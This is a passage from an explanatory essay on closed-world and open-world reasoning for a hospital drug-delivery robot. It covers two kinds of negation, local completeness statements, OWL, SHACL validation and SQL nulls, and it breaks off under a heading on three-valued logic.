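Bao and colleagues also tested whether language models can follow a stated reading, which matters if a hospital uses one to interpret its rulebook. They generated 120 programs, described them in words and named the semantics in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. A third commercial model, o4-mini, was almost as good except under well-founded semantics, where it scored 81 per cent. It typically identified the loop as undefined but then treated it as false, much as a closed table treats Dev. Three smaller open-weight models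 scored between 31 and 74 per cent across the readings. The main test used programs of only one size, so the perfect scores may not hold for a long rulebook.

When the prompt named no semantics, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on all 120 programs. A modeller therefore shouldn't take agreement between two language models as evidence that they used the intended reading.

### Two kinds of negation at a railway crossing

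In a program with only negation as failure, any basic fact that cannot be proved counts as false, except where there are loops. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, considered the inability to deal directly with incomplete information an important limitation of logic programming. They added a second negation, ¬, which holds only if the program can prove a fact false.

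The standard example concerns a school bus that may cross a railway line if no train is approaching. There are two ways to write the rule:

Cross ← not Train

Cross ← ¬Train

The first rule lets the bus cross if there is no evidence that a train is coming, while the second requires evidence that no train is coming. The rules give the same result if a working sensor always reports either a train or no train. If the sensor loses power, the first rule lets the bus cross whether or not there is a train, while the second keeps it waiting. In *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming*, Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues call the second rule safer. In their logic, ¬Train implies "not Train", so the second rule never lets the bus cross when the first wouldn't.

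Official instructions to drivers follow the second reading. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' *10.4 Railroad-highway Crossings* tells bus drivers to cross only if they can see far enough to "know for certain that no trains are approaching". The Louisiana Administrative Code requires school bus drivers at a crossing with several tracks to be certain, after a train has passed, that it wasn't hiding another train.

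The hidden train also matters for how a program updates its facts. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses three rules:

Cross ← ¬Train

Wait ← Train

Listen ← not Train, not ¬Train

The third rule covers the case in which there is no evidence either way. Once a train has passed, the program should withdraw the fact Train without adding ¬Train, so that the driver listens again. If the program added ¬Train, the driver would cross and might meet another train.

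Negation as failure is sometimes the safer choice, depending on what the program allows when a search finds nothing. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* includes the rule "¬Cross ← not ¬Train", which forbids crossing unless the program can prove that no train is coming. If the sensor is dead, the program can't prove this, so the bus stays off the track.

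For the robot, the two versions of the delivery rule are:

MayGive(p, d) ← Ordered(p, d), not Allergic(p, d)

MayGive(p, d) ← Ordered(p, d), ¬Allergic(p, d)

The first version allows penicillin for Dev, while the second forbids it for him, and also for Ben and Cora until the hospital adds a separate entry for "no known allergy to penicillin" to its form. A third rule, like the one for listening, could have the robot call a nurse when a patient's file records neither a penicillin allergy nor the lack of a known one.

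The second version protects Dev only if ¬Allergic comes from evidence. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, shows how to write the closed-world assumption as a rule for a single predicate. For allergies, it would be:

¬Allergic(p, d) ← Patient(p), Drug(d), not Allergic(p, d)

If this line is anywhere in the file, the cautious delivery rule behaves exactly like the incautious one. In the output, the derived ¬Allergic(Dev, penicillin) also looks the same as a negative a nurse recorded, so an auditor has to trace where each negative fact came from.

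### Choosing a reading for each predicate

Because Lifschitz's rule applies to one predicate at a time, a modeller can close some tables and leave others open. He also gives the opposite default, in which a property holds unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A modeller can make the choice in this order:

1. Find every rule whose conclusion depends on the predicate being false. Some of these negations are hidden. "Every drug that a doctor ordered is in the tray" means that no such drug is missing, so the check passes if the list of orders failed to load.
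2. Find out how entries get into the table, and look for one case in which nobody knows the answer. By Reiter's condition, a single such case is enough to rule out closing the whole predicate. (Closing it only for patients whom the nurse has interviewed is a separate option.)
3. Suppose that a true entry is missing, and work out what the robot would then do. If it could cause harm, require ¬P instead of "not P".
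4. Decide what the robot does when it can prove neither P nor ¬P.
5. Write each closure as a separate rule in the file, with the name of whoever vouches for the table.

On the ward, the results might be:

| Predicate | Source of entries | If a true entry is missing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered(p, d) | doctors, through the ordering system | the patient misses a dose, and a nurse can notice | closed |
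| Interviewed(p) | the nurse, after each interview | the nurse repeats an interview | closed |
| Allergic(p, d) | patients' answers | the patient may receive a harmful drug | require ¬Allergic |
| PersonAhead(s) | a sensor on the robot | the robot may hit someone | require ¬PersonAhead |

The third step can give different results for two rules that use the same predicate. If the record of the tray's contents omits a drug, the delivery rule only delays a dose, but a rule that lets the robot leave an empty tray unlocked would expose the drug to anyone passing. The second rule should require proof that the tray is empty, even if the first treats the record as complete.

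A modeller can test the choice by deleting a row, such as Ana's allergy, and asking again whether she may have penicillin. With "not Allergic", the answer changes from no to yes, so safety depends on that row being there. With ¬Allergic and no closure rule, deleting rows can produce new refusals but never a new delivery. A failed data transfer could easily leave the whole allergy table empty, and under the closed reading the robot may then give any patient any drug that a doctor has ordered.

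A table may also have been wrongly closed if the system gives definite answers about people it has no information on, such as a patient who arrived a minute ago, or if nurses keep adding allergies for patients whom the robot had treated as having none. If 15 of the next 200 patients without a row report an allergy when asked, reading a missing row as "no allergy" is wrong for 7.5 per cent of them, and the hospital can compare that figure with the risk it is willing to accept.

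A table that is open when it should be closed causes visible trouble sooner. Queries of the form "who does not...?" return nobody, as in Reiter's school, and the robot refuses routine deliveries. The risk is that staff will get the robot moving by entering "no known allergy" for everyone at once. The file would then contain a negative fact about Dev that looks like evidence, although nobody has asked him.

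## Declaring where information is complete

A *local closed-world statement* declares that information is complete for one stated part of the domain, such as the patients whom the nurse has interviewed. The modeller can use one instead of closing the whole allergy table or leaving all of it open.

### Listing a directory

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built a "softbot", a software agent that carried out tasks on a Unix computer by issuing commands. The softbot couldn't assume that a file didn't exist just because it had no record of the file. But if it treated everything unrecorded as unknown, it could never conclude that it had write-protected every file in a directory, since there might be another it had no record of.

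Golden, Etzioni and Weld point out in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (1994) that some commands return exhaustive information. For example, "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. If the softbot runs it in the directory /tex and it returns only paper.tex and proofs.tex, the softbot can conclude that the file foo is not in /tex, but it can't tell whether foo is elsewhere on the system.

The softbot can't store all these negative facts, because there are infinitely many possible files. Instead it keeps two databases. One contains individual facts, each marked true or false. The other contains statements of the form LCW(Φ), where Φ is a formula with variables, such as In(f, /tex). LCW(Φ) means that the first database contains every true instance of Φ. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) gives an equivalent definition, in which the agent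 knows whether each instance of Φ is true or false.

To find out whether foo is in /tex, the softbot takes these steps:

1. It looks for In(foo, /tex) in the first database and, if the fact is there, returns its truth value.
2. If the fact isn't there, it checks whether the second database implies LCW(In(foo, /tex)). If so, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The global closed-world assumption would answer "false" in the third step too.

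### Gaining and losing completeness

The softbot can combine completeness statements. If it knows all of Smith's files and all the files in /tex, it also knows all of Smith's files in /tex. In general, LCW(P) and LCW(Q) imply LCW(P ∧ Q), because whenever P ∧ Q is true, P and Q are both true and therefore on record. The converse fails, since a full list of Smith's files in /tex may leave out files he keeps elsewhere.

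Completeness also follows when a property can have only one value. A file has a single word count, so once a command returns 42 for paper.tex, the softbot can infer that every other count is wrong. The planner automatically adds such consequences to its descriptions of commands.

Observing files can only add completeness statements, but changing files can also destroy them. Suppose the softbot knows every file in the directory /papers and the length of each:

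| Action | Knows every file in /papers? | Knows all their lengths? |
|---|---|---|
| Compress one file | yes | no |
| Move in a file of unknown length | yes | no |
| Move a file out | yes | yes |
| Delete every file | yes | yes |

Golden and colleagues call the first case *information loss*, because the length of a file already in the set becomes unknown. The second is *domain growth*, because a new object enters the set. In the second case, the planner can restore complete information by measuring the new file. If the statement covers only the PostScript files in the directory, the planner need only establish that the new file isn't one. Moving a file out of the directory doesn't invalidate the statement, because the softbot still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

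These rules work only for changes that the softbot makes or is told about, so the planner assumes that nobody else changes the files without its knowledge. In practice, the researchers relaxed this assumption by giving facts and completeness statements expiry times and by having the softbot recover from errors caused by wrong information.

### The experiment on redundant searches

Without completeness statements, a software agent may keep looking for information it already has. Golden and colleagues give the example of searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. If the airline's own list shows no such flight, the software can skip contacting travel agents only if it knows that the list is complete.

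The researchers tested the softbot with and without completeness statements on two sets of Unix tasks. A typical task was to find a file of more than 5,000 words containing the word "theorem", and others involved moving files. Both databases started empty, and the softbot kept what it learned from one task to the next. Each task was limited to 100 seconds of processor time.

| Tasks | Completeness statements | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor seconds |
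|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The softbot finished every task with the statements, but without them it ran out of time on eight tasks in the first set and one in the second. In a typical file search, the statements eliminated all redundant observations, which otherwise included 16 directory listings and 6 checks of the current directory. Maintaining the statements added less than 15 per cent to the computation needed for each plan.

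Most of the time saved probably came from the tasks that timed out. If the totals include them, the eight timeouts in the first set account for about 800 of the 966 seconds. That set contained nine impossible tasks, and an agent can give up on an impossible task only when it knows there is nowhere left to look. In the second set, the 13 tasks the softbot finished without the statements took about 60 seconds, so the statements may have saved little or no time on easy tasks. The experiment measured only efficiency and didn't test how often a completeness statement was false, which matters more for a safety proof.

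### The price of fast answers

A planner checks its completeness statements constantly, so each check has to be fast. In *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates*, Golden, Weld and Etzioni (1994) looked for a compromise between full logical treatments of closed-world reasoning, such as circumscription, and planners that just assumed a closed world. Their update rules cover completeness statements about conjunctions, such as "all files that are in /papers and have length n".

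This restriction discards some information. After the softbot compresses one file in /papers, it still knows the length of every other file. But a conjunction like this can't express "all the files except that one", so the softbot drops the whole statement about lengths. It may then answer "unknown" to a question it had enough information to settle. The softbot would then run a redundant command, and the hospital robot would ask the nurse an unnecessary question. This loss is acceptable because the robot won't wrongly conclude that a patient has no allergy as long as its facts and completeness statements are true.

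Later methods recovered some of what was lost. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, describe their inference method as sound, complete and still tractable. It can infer everything the softbot's method could. Babaian and Schmolze (2006), in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, claim the same three properties for a representation that also works when the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

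### Databases that are complete in places

Database researchers developed the same idea separately. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases* (Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues) credits Motro (1989) with perhaps the first study of partially complete databases. The paper builds on a notation from Levy (1996), whose example was a film database that is complete for films made after 1965.

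In one example, a computer science department has a table of phone numbers that is complete for the department's members but not for outside collaborators. Bart Delvaux is a member, so the answer to whether he has a number that isn't in the table is "no". Lien Desmet works in philosophy, so the answer to the same question about her is "unknown", even though the table lists two numbers for her.

A declaration LCWA(P(x), Ψ(x)) states that the table for P is complete wherever the condition Ψ holds. The researchers call Ψ the "window of expertise". In logic, the declaration means:

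∀x (Ψ(x) → (P(x) → x is in the table for P))

If Ψ is always true, the declaration is Reiter's closed-world assumption for P, and if Ψ is always false, P is entirely open. Ψ describes the world, not the table, so a program can use the declaration for a particular person only if it can prove that Ψ holds for that person.

Levy asked when a query has a complete answer even though the database is incomplete. He reduced this to the question of whether inserting the rows that might be missing could change the answer. For example, if a database is missing only films from 1965 or earlier, its list of films from the 1970s is complete, but its list of films by a director who started in the 1950s may not be.

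Answering arbitrary queries exactly is intractable in general, according to Denecker and colleagues. Their faster methods may miss some answers that are certain, but they don't return uncertain answers as certain.

### Penicillin for Ben and Cora

The modeller can now declare LCWA(Allergic(p, d), Interviewed(p)), which means that the table lists every allergy of every patient whom the nurse has interviewed. The table has only one row, so the declaration amounts to:

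∀p ∀d (Interviewed(p) → (Allergic(p, d) → p = Ana ∧ d = penicillin))

Suppose doctors have ordered penicillin for Ben, Cora and Dev. The nurse has interviewed Ben, and under the declaration, any interviewed patient who is allergic to penicillin must be Ana. Ben and Ana are different people, so the robot can prove that Ben is not allergic. The cautious delivery rule requires a proof of ¬Allergic, so the robot can now bring him the drug. The same argument works for Cora, whom the nurse has also interviewed. Nobody has interviewed Dev, so the declaration holds whether or not he is allergic. The robot can't prove either answer, so it calls the nurse.

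In a logic program, the declaration is a small change to Lifschitz's closure rule, with Interviewed(p) in place of Patient(p):

¬Allergic(p, d) ← Interviewed(p), Drug(d), not Allergic(p, d)

If the nurse forgets to record an interview, the robot asks an unnecessary question, but if she records one that didn't happen, it may deliver a harmful drug.

The declaration can also be wrong even after an interview, because Ben can report only the allergies he knows about. If he has never taken penicillin, he may not know whether he is allergic to it. If the nurse asked only about antibiotics, the declaration should cover only antibiotics. The modeller therefore has to read the interview form before writing the declaration, and perhaps ask a doctor how often patients are wrong about their allergies.

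### Admissions, old interviews and lost rows

Suppose the nurse interviews Dev as well, and the modeller simplifies the declaration to "the table is complete for every patient on the ward". This is true until a new patient, Eli, arrives. His admission is domain growth, like moving an unmeasured file into /papers. If nobody withdraws the declaration, the theory implies that Eli has no allergies, and the robot may bring him penicillin before anyone has spoken to him. The hospital can interview Eli at once, or go back to the declaration about interviewed patients, which stays true when he arrives. Discharging a patient causes no problem under either declaration.

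Even the more careful declaration can become false when an interview is out of date. Suppose Ben tells the nurse on Monday that he has no allergies, then reacts badly to a first dose of penicillin on Wednesday. A doctor writes this on a paper chart, but nobody updates the table. Interviewed(Ben) is still true, so the theory still implies that he isn't allergic. The modeller can treat a reaction as information loss, so that any report of one makes Ben's allergies unknown until somebody interviews him again, but this works only if the robot receives the report.

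The modeller can also follow the softbot and give each interview an expiry time, say 24 hours. A safety proof must then allow for interviews that expire during the plan. If the robot starts a six-hour round when Ben's interview is 20 hours old, the proof covers deliveries to him only for the first four hours. Alternatively, the nurse could ask each patient just before the delivery. De Giacomo and Levesque show in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* that sensing at the right time can reduce open-world reasoning to closed-world reasoning.

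Local closure also makes lost rows dangerous again. The nurse has interviewed Ana, so if Ana's row disappears from the allergy table, the declaration implies that she has no allergies. The worst case is a failed data transfer that empties the allergy table but leaves the interview records intact.

Recording a count protects against this. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes *cardinality assertions*, which give the true number of entries without listing them. If Marie Curie received 37 awards and a knowledge base lists two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5 per cent. The nurse could record after each interview how many allergies the patient reported, one for Ana and none for Ben. The closure rule would then apply to a patient only if the number of rows matches the count. If Ana's row disappears,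 the robot finds no rows where there should be one and stops treating her record as complete.

### Estimating what is missing

Large knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, seldom have someone who can vouch for each entry, so researchers try to estimate where they are complete. One common rule, the *partial completeness assumption*, is that a subject with at least one entry for a property has all of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true in practice. It would be a poor rule for allergies. Because Ana has penicillin on file, it implies that she has no other allergies, and it gives no information about Ben, who has no allergy on file, even though the nurse has interviewed him.

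Better estimators combine several signals, such as whether the number of entries has stopped changing and whether the subject is famous. In tests on Wikidata and another knowledge base, YAGO, one combined method reached F1 scores of 90 to 100 per cent for nine of ten properties, all except spouses. Estimates this accurate are useful for deciding where editors should work, but a safety proof can't use them as premises. A method with an F1 of 90 per cent can have a precision as low as 82 per cent, which means that 18 of every 100 entries it calls complete are not.

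Razniewski and colleagues expected language models to affect this work, though completeness research had not yet used them in 2023. In *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address the related problem of how a language model should reason when premises are missing. They write that existing research mostly assumes the model has every premise it needs.

A hospital could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches and marks seven fish, releases them, and later finds marks on 40 per cent of a second catch. If the second catch is representative, the seven marked fish are about 40 per cent of the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 17. Researchers have adapted the method to Wikidata by treating each edit as a sample from the real world. Their estimates approached the true number of entities for five of the eight classes they tested.

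On the ward, suppose the nurse's interviews have produced 20 allergies. A pharmacist then questions a random sample of the same patients without seeing the table and finds 15 allergies, 12 of which the nurse had recorded. The table seems to contain 80 per cent of the allergies, which puts the total at 20/0.8 = 25, so about five are missing, including the three the pharmacist found. The estimate is too low if both interviewers tend to miss the same allergies, for instance because a patient is too confused to mention them. A single new allergy in an interviewed patient shows that the declaration is false, though finding none in a second round wouldn't prove the table complete.

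## Using an ontology that leaves the world open

The allergy table lists drugs as unrelated names, so the robot can't tell from it that a patient allergic to penicillin should also avoid amoxicillin. The modeller can take such knowledge from a medical ontology instead of writing it out. Many ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). OWL is based on *description logics*, fragments of first-order logic that describe individuals such as Ana, classes such as Patient, and two-place relations called roles, such as Allergic.

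A small patient ontology might contain four axioms:

Inpatient ⊑ Patient

∃Allergic.⊤ ⊑ Patient

⊤ ⊑ ∀Allergic.Drug

Bed ⊑ ≤1 occupant.⊤

The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of", so the first axiom means that every inpatient is a patient. ∃Allergic.⊤ is the class of everything that is allergic to something, and the second axiom, a *domain* axiom, makes every member of that class a patient. The third, a *range* axiom, means that if something is allergic to x, then x is a drug. The fourth limits each bed to at most one occupant. The facts are that Ana, Ben, Cora and Dev are inpatients and that Ana is allergic to penicillin.

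### Three surprises for database users

If someone asks which patients are not allergic to penicillin, and the records list only the allergies patients have, an OWL reasoner returns nobody, because a missing allergy record doesn't prove that the patient has no allergy. For the same reason, a query in classical logic for the teachers who don't teach B in Reiter's school example returns no one.

OWL also makes no *unique-name assumption*, which is the assumption that different names refer to different objects. Suppose the records list both Ana and "A. Silva" as occupants of bed 4. A database that allows one occupant per bed would reject the second entry. Given the same rule, an OWL reasoner infers that Ana and A. Silva are the same person, and so that A. Silva is allergic to penicillin. This is useful if the hospital has registered Ana twice. But if a clerk types bed 4 for Ben by mistake, the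 reasoner merges Ben with Ana, and every drug ordered for him counts as ordered for her.

For the typing error to produce a contradiction, the modeller has to state that the names refer to different people. OWL allows this to be done for a whole list in one statement, rather than separately for each pair, which would take 4,950 statements for 100 names. Without this information, a reasoner can't conclude from two names on a form that two different nurses signed it.

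The third surprise is that domain and range axioms lead a reasoner to infer new facts rather than reject bad data. Grimm and Motik (2005), in *Closed World Reasoning in the Semantic Web through Epistemic Operators*, use an example ontology with a domain axiom that anything with a topping is a pizza. If somebody records a topping on an ice cream, a reasoner infers that the ice cream is a pizza. Similarly, if a clerk swaps two columns and enters Allergic(penicillin, Dev), the reasoner infers that penicillin is a patient and Dev is a drug. It reports no error, because no axiom prevents something from being both a patient and a drug. Adding Patient ⊓ Drug ⊑ ⊥, which means that nothing is both, produces a contradiction, since Dev is already an inpatient. Without that axiom, nobody is warned that Dev's real allergy is missing from the file.

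### Why shared vocabularies stay open

These results make more sense when many organisations contribute to the data. In Grimm and Motik's example, two pizza services describe their menus with the same public ontology, but each marks only some of its pizzas as spicy or not spicy. A closed-world reading would treat every unmarked pizza as mild. Under open-world semantics, software can add the second menu to the first without withdrawing any conclusion already drawn. A medical vocabulary that grows with each new drug needs the same property, or each release could overturn conclusions that hospitals had already used.

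*SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) cites Riskman, which covers the risk management of medical devices, as an example of an ontology with accompanying constraints. In principle, manufacturers can add their own devices and hazards to such an ontology, while the constraints check whether a particular file is complete.

The hospital robot needs more than a shared vocabulary. Its cautious delivery rule requires a proof that the patient is *not* allergic, so the modeller has to add some closure.

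### Negative facts and enumerated classes

The simplest method is to state each negative fact, such as ¬Allergic(Ben, penicillin). This method needs no new semantics, and an auditor can trace each fact to an interview, but it requires a negative fact for nearly every pair of a patient and a drug.

An *enumerated class* covers many at once by listing all its members in braces:

Interviewed ⊓ ∃Allergic.{penicillin} ⊑ {Ana}

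This is the earlier local closed-world declaration for one drug, written in OWL. As before, it settles the question for Ben and Cora and leaves it open for Dev, if the four names refer to different people.

However, the axiom is an ordinary premise, so it still holds when new data is added. If the nurse records a penicillin allergy for Ben, the theory becomes contradictory, unless nobody has stated that Ben and Ana are different people, in which case it implies that Ben is Ana. Somebody has to edit the list in braces after every new allergy, and each drug needs its own axiom. Grimm and Motik point out that OWL can enumerate the members of a class but has no equivalent for roles.

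### Asking what the file establishes

Grimm and Motik's second objection to enumeration is that first-order logic can't express statements about the state of the knowledge base itself, such as "Ben's file contains no allergy". They use an operator K, read as "known". The class KC contains the individuals that belong to C in every model of the ontology, and ¬KC contains the rest.

Their example is a customer who wants pizzas that aren't spicy. An ordinary query for non-spicy pizzas misses the margarita, because nobody has classified it. Asking for all pizzas that aren't on record as spicy brings in one with chilli. Their epistemic query asks for pizzas that are non-spicy, or that are not known to be spicy but are known to have no chilli topping:

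| Pizza | What is on record | Ordinary query | Closed query | Epistemic query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normalChili | chilli topping | no | yes | no |
| mildChili | chilli topping, not spicy | yes | yes | yes |
| margarita | only tomato and mozzarella | no | yes | yes |
| vesufo | spicy, no chilli topping | no | no | no |

For the ward, the query could be:

KInterviewed ⊓ ¬K∃Allergic.{penicillin}

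It returns Ben and Cora. If Ben's allergy is recorded later, he drops out of the answer and nobody has to edit an axiom. But the answer is based only on the file, and the safety specification is about Ben's actual allergies, so the proof still needs the premise that the file contains every allergy of an interviewed patient.

A second operator, A, read as "assumed", lets the modeller write Reiter's default rules as axioms. The pizza ontology could then include the default that pizzas without chilli are not spicy. Everyone who uses the ontology would be committed to that conjecture, not only a customer who makes it in a query.

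Grimm and Motik acknowledged that the theory they built on covered only a simple description logic, without the reasoning about equality that OWL needs for axioms like the one about beds. They also expected the operators to make modelling harder for people who already struggled with OWL. Epistemic queries alone are more practical, because a program can reduce them to a series of ordinary OWL reasoning steps, provided the ontology contains no enumerated classes or universal roles (roles that link everything to everything).

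### Integrity constraints

An *integrity constraint* checks a knowledge base without adding facts to it. Suppose an ontology has an axiom that every interviewed patient was interviewed by a nurse. If Dev's file records an interview but names no nurse, an OWL reasoner infers that some unnamed nurse conducted it. If the same statement were a constraint, the checker would report that the nurse's name is missing.

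Grimm and Motik write constraints with the operators K and A. Their example requires that every known pizza be recorded as either spicy or not spicy. The margarita and normalChili both violate it, so the knowledge base is contradictory until somebody classifies them. A hospital could likewise require that each patient be recorded as either having or not having a penicillin allergy. A single missing entry would then make the whole knowledge base contradictory, so the robot shouldn't try to prove anything from it until somebody fills in the entry.

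In 2007, Motik, Horrocks and Sattler proposed a different semantics in *Bridging the gap between OWL and relational databases*. Oudshoorn and colleagues describe it as checking constraints against minimal models that introduce a new object for each "there is some" statement. They object that this can make good data fail. For example, suppose John is a pet owner with one recorded pet, the hamster Ace. Under the ontology, every pet owner has a pet, and the constraint requires all of John's pets to be hamsters. The data already satisfy both, but the procedure adds a second pet for John. The constraint then fails because nothing makes the new pet a hamster.

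### Closed predicates

A modeller can declare a class or role to be a *closed predicate*, meaning that it holds of exactly the individuals or pairs listed for it in the data, and leave the other predicates open. Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2013), in *Ontology-Based Data Access with Closed Predicates is Inherently Intractable (Sometimes)*, suggest using closed predicates for geographical databases. In OpenStreetMap, for example, the geographical data could be closed while annotations such as "popular Thai restaurant" stay open. Their semantics includes the *standard-name assumption*, under which each name in the data refers to itself, so different names refer to different objects.

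In one of their examples, the ontology places a company in an unspecified Scandinavian country. The data list Denmark, Norway and Sweden as Scandinavian countries that export timber. Under the open reading, it isn't certain that the company is based in a country that exports timber, because there might be a fourth Scandinavian country that doesn't. If the modeller closes the class of Scandinavian countries, it becomes certain.

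The extra computation comes from reasoning by cases. Suppose that Denmark and Sweden export milk, Norway exports oil, and the company is based in one of the three. Its country then exports milk or oil, but we can't infer either one. With 30 such companies there are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, ways to assign them to countries, and for some queries no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

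Lutz and colleagues studied two lightweight description logics, DL-Lite and EL. For each ontology with closed predicates, answering *conjunctive queries*, which ask whether certain facts hold together, is either tractable or coNP-hard as the data grow, with the ontology and query fixed. A polynomial-time test determines which. In all the tractable cases, closing predicates adds no answers to these queries and only rejects data that violate the closure. *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates* (Lutz, Seylan and Wolter, 2019) later extended the analysis to individual queries and to a more expressive logic.

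This is less discouraging for the robot than it sounds. The 2013 paper also shows that the part of a query about closed predicates can use all of first-order logic, including negation, without raising the complexity. The modeller could close a class called PenicillinList, whose only member is Ana, and add:

Interviewed ⊓ ∃Allergic.{penicillin} ⊑ PenicillinList

For Ben, Cora and Dev, this axiom has the same consequences as the enumerated class, but it doesn't have to change when the list grows. The robot can query for interviewed patients who are not on the list. If the nurse records an allergy for Ben but forgets to put him on the list, the data contradict the closure, and a consistency check finds the mistake before the robot delivers anything. Closing Allergic would repeat the earlier error about Dev.

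### SHACL

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) is W3C's standard for checking data stored as graphs. A *shape* selects some nodes, such as all patients, and lists constraints on them, such as "at least one name". A validator takes the data as complete and reports every violation. The same mistakes therefore lead to different results in OWL and SHACL:

| Rule | Data | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
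|---|---|---|---|
| Every interview has a nurse | Dev's interview names none | infers an unnamed nurse | reports a missing value |
| A bed has at most one occupant | bed 4 has Ana and Ben | infers that Ana is Ben | reports too many values |
| Only patients have allergies | the clerk swapped Dev and penicillin | infers that penicillin is a patient | reports a value of the wrong class |

The latest finished version of SHACL dates from July 2017. W3C published *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) on 28 August as a Working Draft, which it describes as a work in progress that it may still replace. In November 2025 Nicholas Car, a co-chair of the working group, circulated a draft that the group hoped to advance to the next stage, Candidate Recommendation, in January 2026. In March Car wrote that the group was "close to finalising" the specification. *SHACL 1.2 Core* applies a closed-world assumption to its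 own text, since anything that no rule in it makes true counts as false.

Under the new draft, as under the 2017 standard, validators don't have to support OWL reasoning. A set of shapes can request a particular kind of inference, and a validator that can't provide it must report a failure. A hospital should include this request, because otherwise a validator may ignore the ontology without warning. W3C's *First Public Working Draft* of a companion specification adds rules that derive new facts from the data. Such rules need as much scrutiny as the closure rules in a logic program. If one of them gives every inpatient the status "no known allergy" before validation, the validator won't detect files where that information was missing.

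### Validating data together with an ontology

A validator that ignores the ontology can raise false alarms and miss real violations. Suppose a shape requires every person to have a name, and a student's file has only a "student name". The ontology states that a student name is a name, but the validator ignores this and reports that the name is missing. Missing a real violation is more dangerous. Suppose the ontology states that a severe allergy is an allergy, and a shape forbids doctors to order any drug to which the patient is allergic. If Ana's file lists a severe allergy to penicillin and an order for the drug, the validator finds no entry under "allergy" and passes the file.

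Checking the constraint in every model of the ontology doesn't solve the problem. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus give the example of Linda, who must have a pet that isn't a dog and whose only recorded pet is a bird called Blu. Ordinary SHACL accepts her record, but a check of every model rejects it, even if the ontology is empty, because Blu is both a bird and a dog in some models. Their solution is to validate against a single model that adds the facts the ontology implies and as few new objects as possible. In the earlier example, John gets no second pet because Ace already satisfies the axiom.

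For a large family of ontologies, they proved that this kind of validation takes exponential time in the worst case when the ontology, shapes and data can all grow. When only the data grow, it takes polynomial time. A hospital is closer to the second case because its patient data change much more often than its vocabulary, but validation could still be slow with a large ontology.

A more practical method is to rewrite the shapes so that they include the ontology's consequences. *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt, 2026) presents SHAcOWL, a tool that does this. For the student, the new shape accepts either a name or a student name. The rewritten shapes find the same violations as reasoning first and validating afterwards, and any standard SHACL validator can run them on any data. In the paper's benchmark, this method was generally faster than the two-step one.

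The tool covers only part of OWL. It excludes axioms that imply that further objects exist, such as "every patient has a responsible nurse", and the current version doesn't handle axioms that form a cycle. Its developers say the remaining language is expressive enough for Riskman. A modeller whose ontology falls outside these limits can run a reasoner first, but then has to repeat both steps whenever the data change.

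### A valid record for Dev

Suppose the hospital writes a shape that requires every inpatient to have either an allergy entry or an entry for "no known allergies", with a nurse's name and a date. Dev's file has neither, so the validator reports the omission and the robot calls the nurse.

A busy clerk then clears the warning by entering "no known allergies" for Dev, with a nurse's name and today's date, although nobody has asked him. The file now passes validation because the record has the required form, even though Dev is still allergic to penicillin. The shape can also miss a lost row. If Ana has two allergies on file and one disappears, the other still satisfies the shape.

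The validator's result therefore can't replace ¬Allergic(Dev, penicillin) in the safety proof. Deriving that formula from the result requires the premise that any patient whose file contains "no known allergies" has no allergies. No SHACL validator can test that premise, because it takes only the file and the shapes as input.

### Choosing a method

A modeller can choose among these methods in the following order:

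1. Decide whether the proof needs a fact about the patient or about the record. To prove that Ben isn't allergic, use negative facts, an enumerated class or a closed predicate. Constraints and SHACL can only stop the robot when something is missing or malformed.
2. State which names refer to different people, and check for patients whom the hospital has registered twice. A SHACL validator treats two names as two people, so it won't detect a duplicate registration by itself.
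3. Keep closure out of the shared ontology. Put it in a file that belongs to the hospital, or in the robot's own queries, so that other users don't inherit an assumption about one ward.
4. Use negative facts or an enumerated class if the information rarely changes. For a list that changes daily, use a closed predicate, and run the test of Lutz and colleagues if the ontology is in DL-Lite or EL. If the test finds that queries may be intractable, query only the closed part or go back to explicit negative facts.
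5. Write shapes for every entry on which the closure depends, such as the date of an interview. Then give the validator a record that is wrong only because of the ontology, like Ana's severe allergy. If the record passes, rewrite the shapes or run a reasoner before validation.
6. Check a sample of valid records against fresh interviews, as the pharmacist did with the allergy table. If valid records often turn out to be wrong, the hospital has to change how staff fill them in, because stricter shapes won't make the entries true.

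## Querying tables with unknown values

The nurse finally interviews Dev. He remembers that a drug once gave him a severe rash, but not which drug, so she adds the row (Dev, NULL) to the allergy table. A *null* marks a missing or unknown value.

A doctor then asks which patients can have penicillin. In SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, a natural way to ask is to look for patients who are not in the list of those allergic to penicillin:

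```
SELECT name FROM Patients
WHERE name NOT IN
  (SELECT patient FROM Allergies WHERE drug = 'penicillin')
```

The query returns Ben, Cora and Dev, although the null may stand for penicillin.

### Three-valued logic

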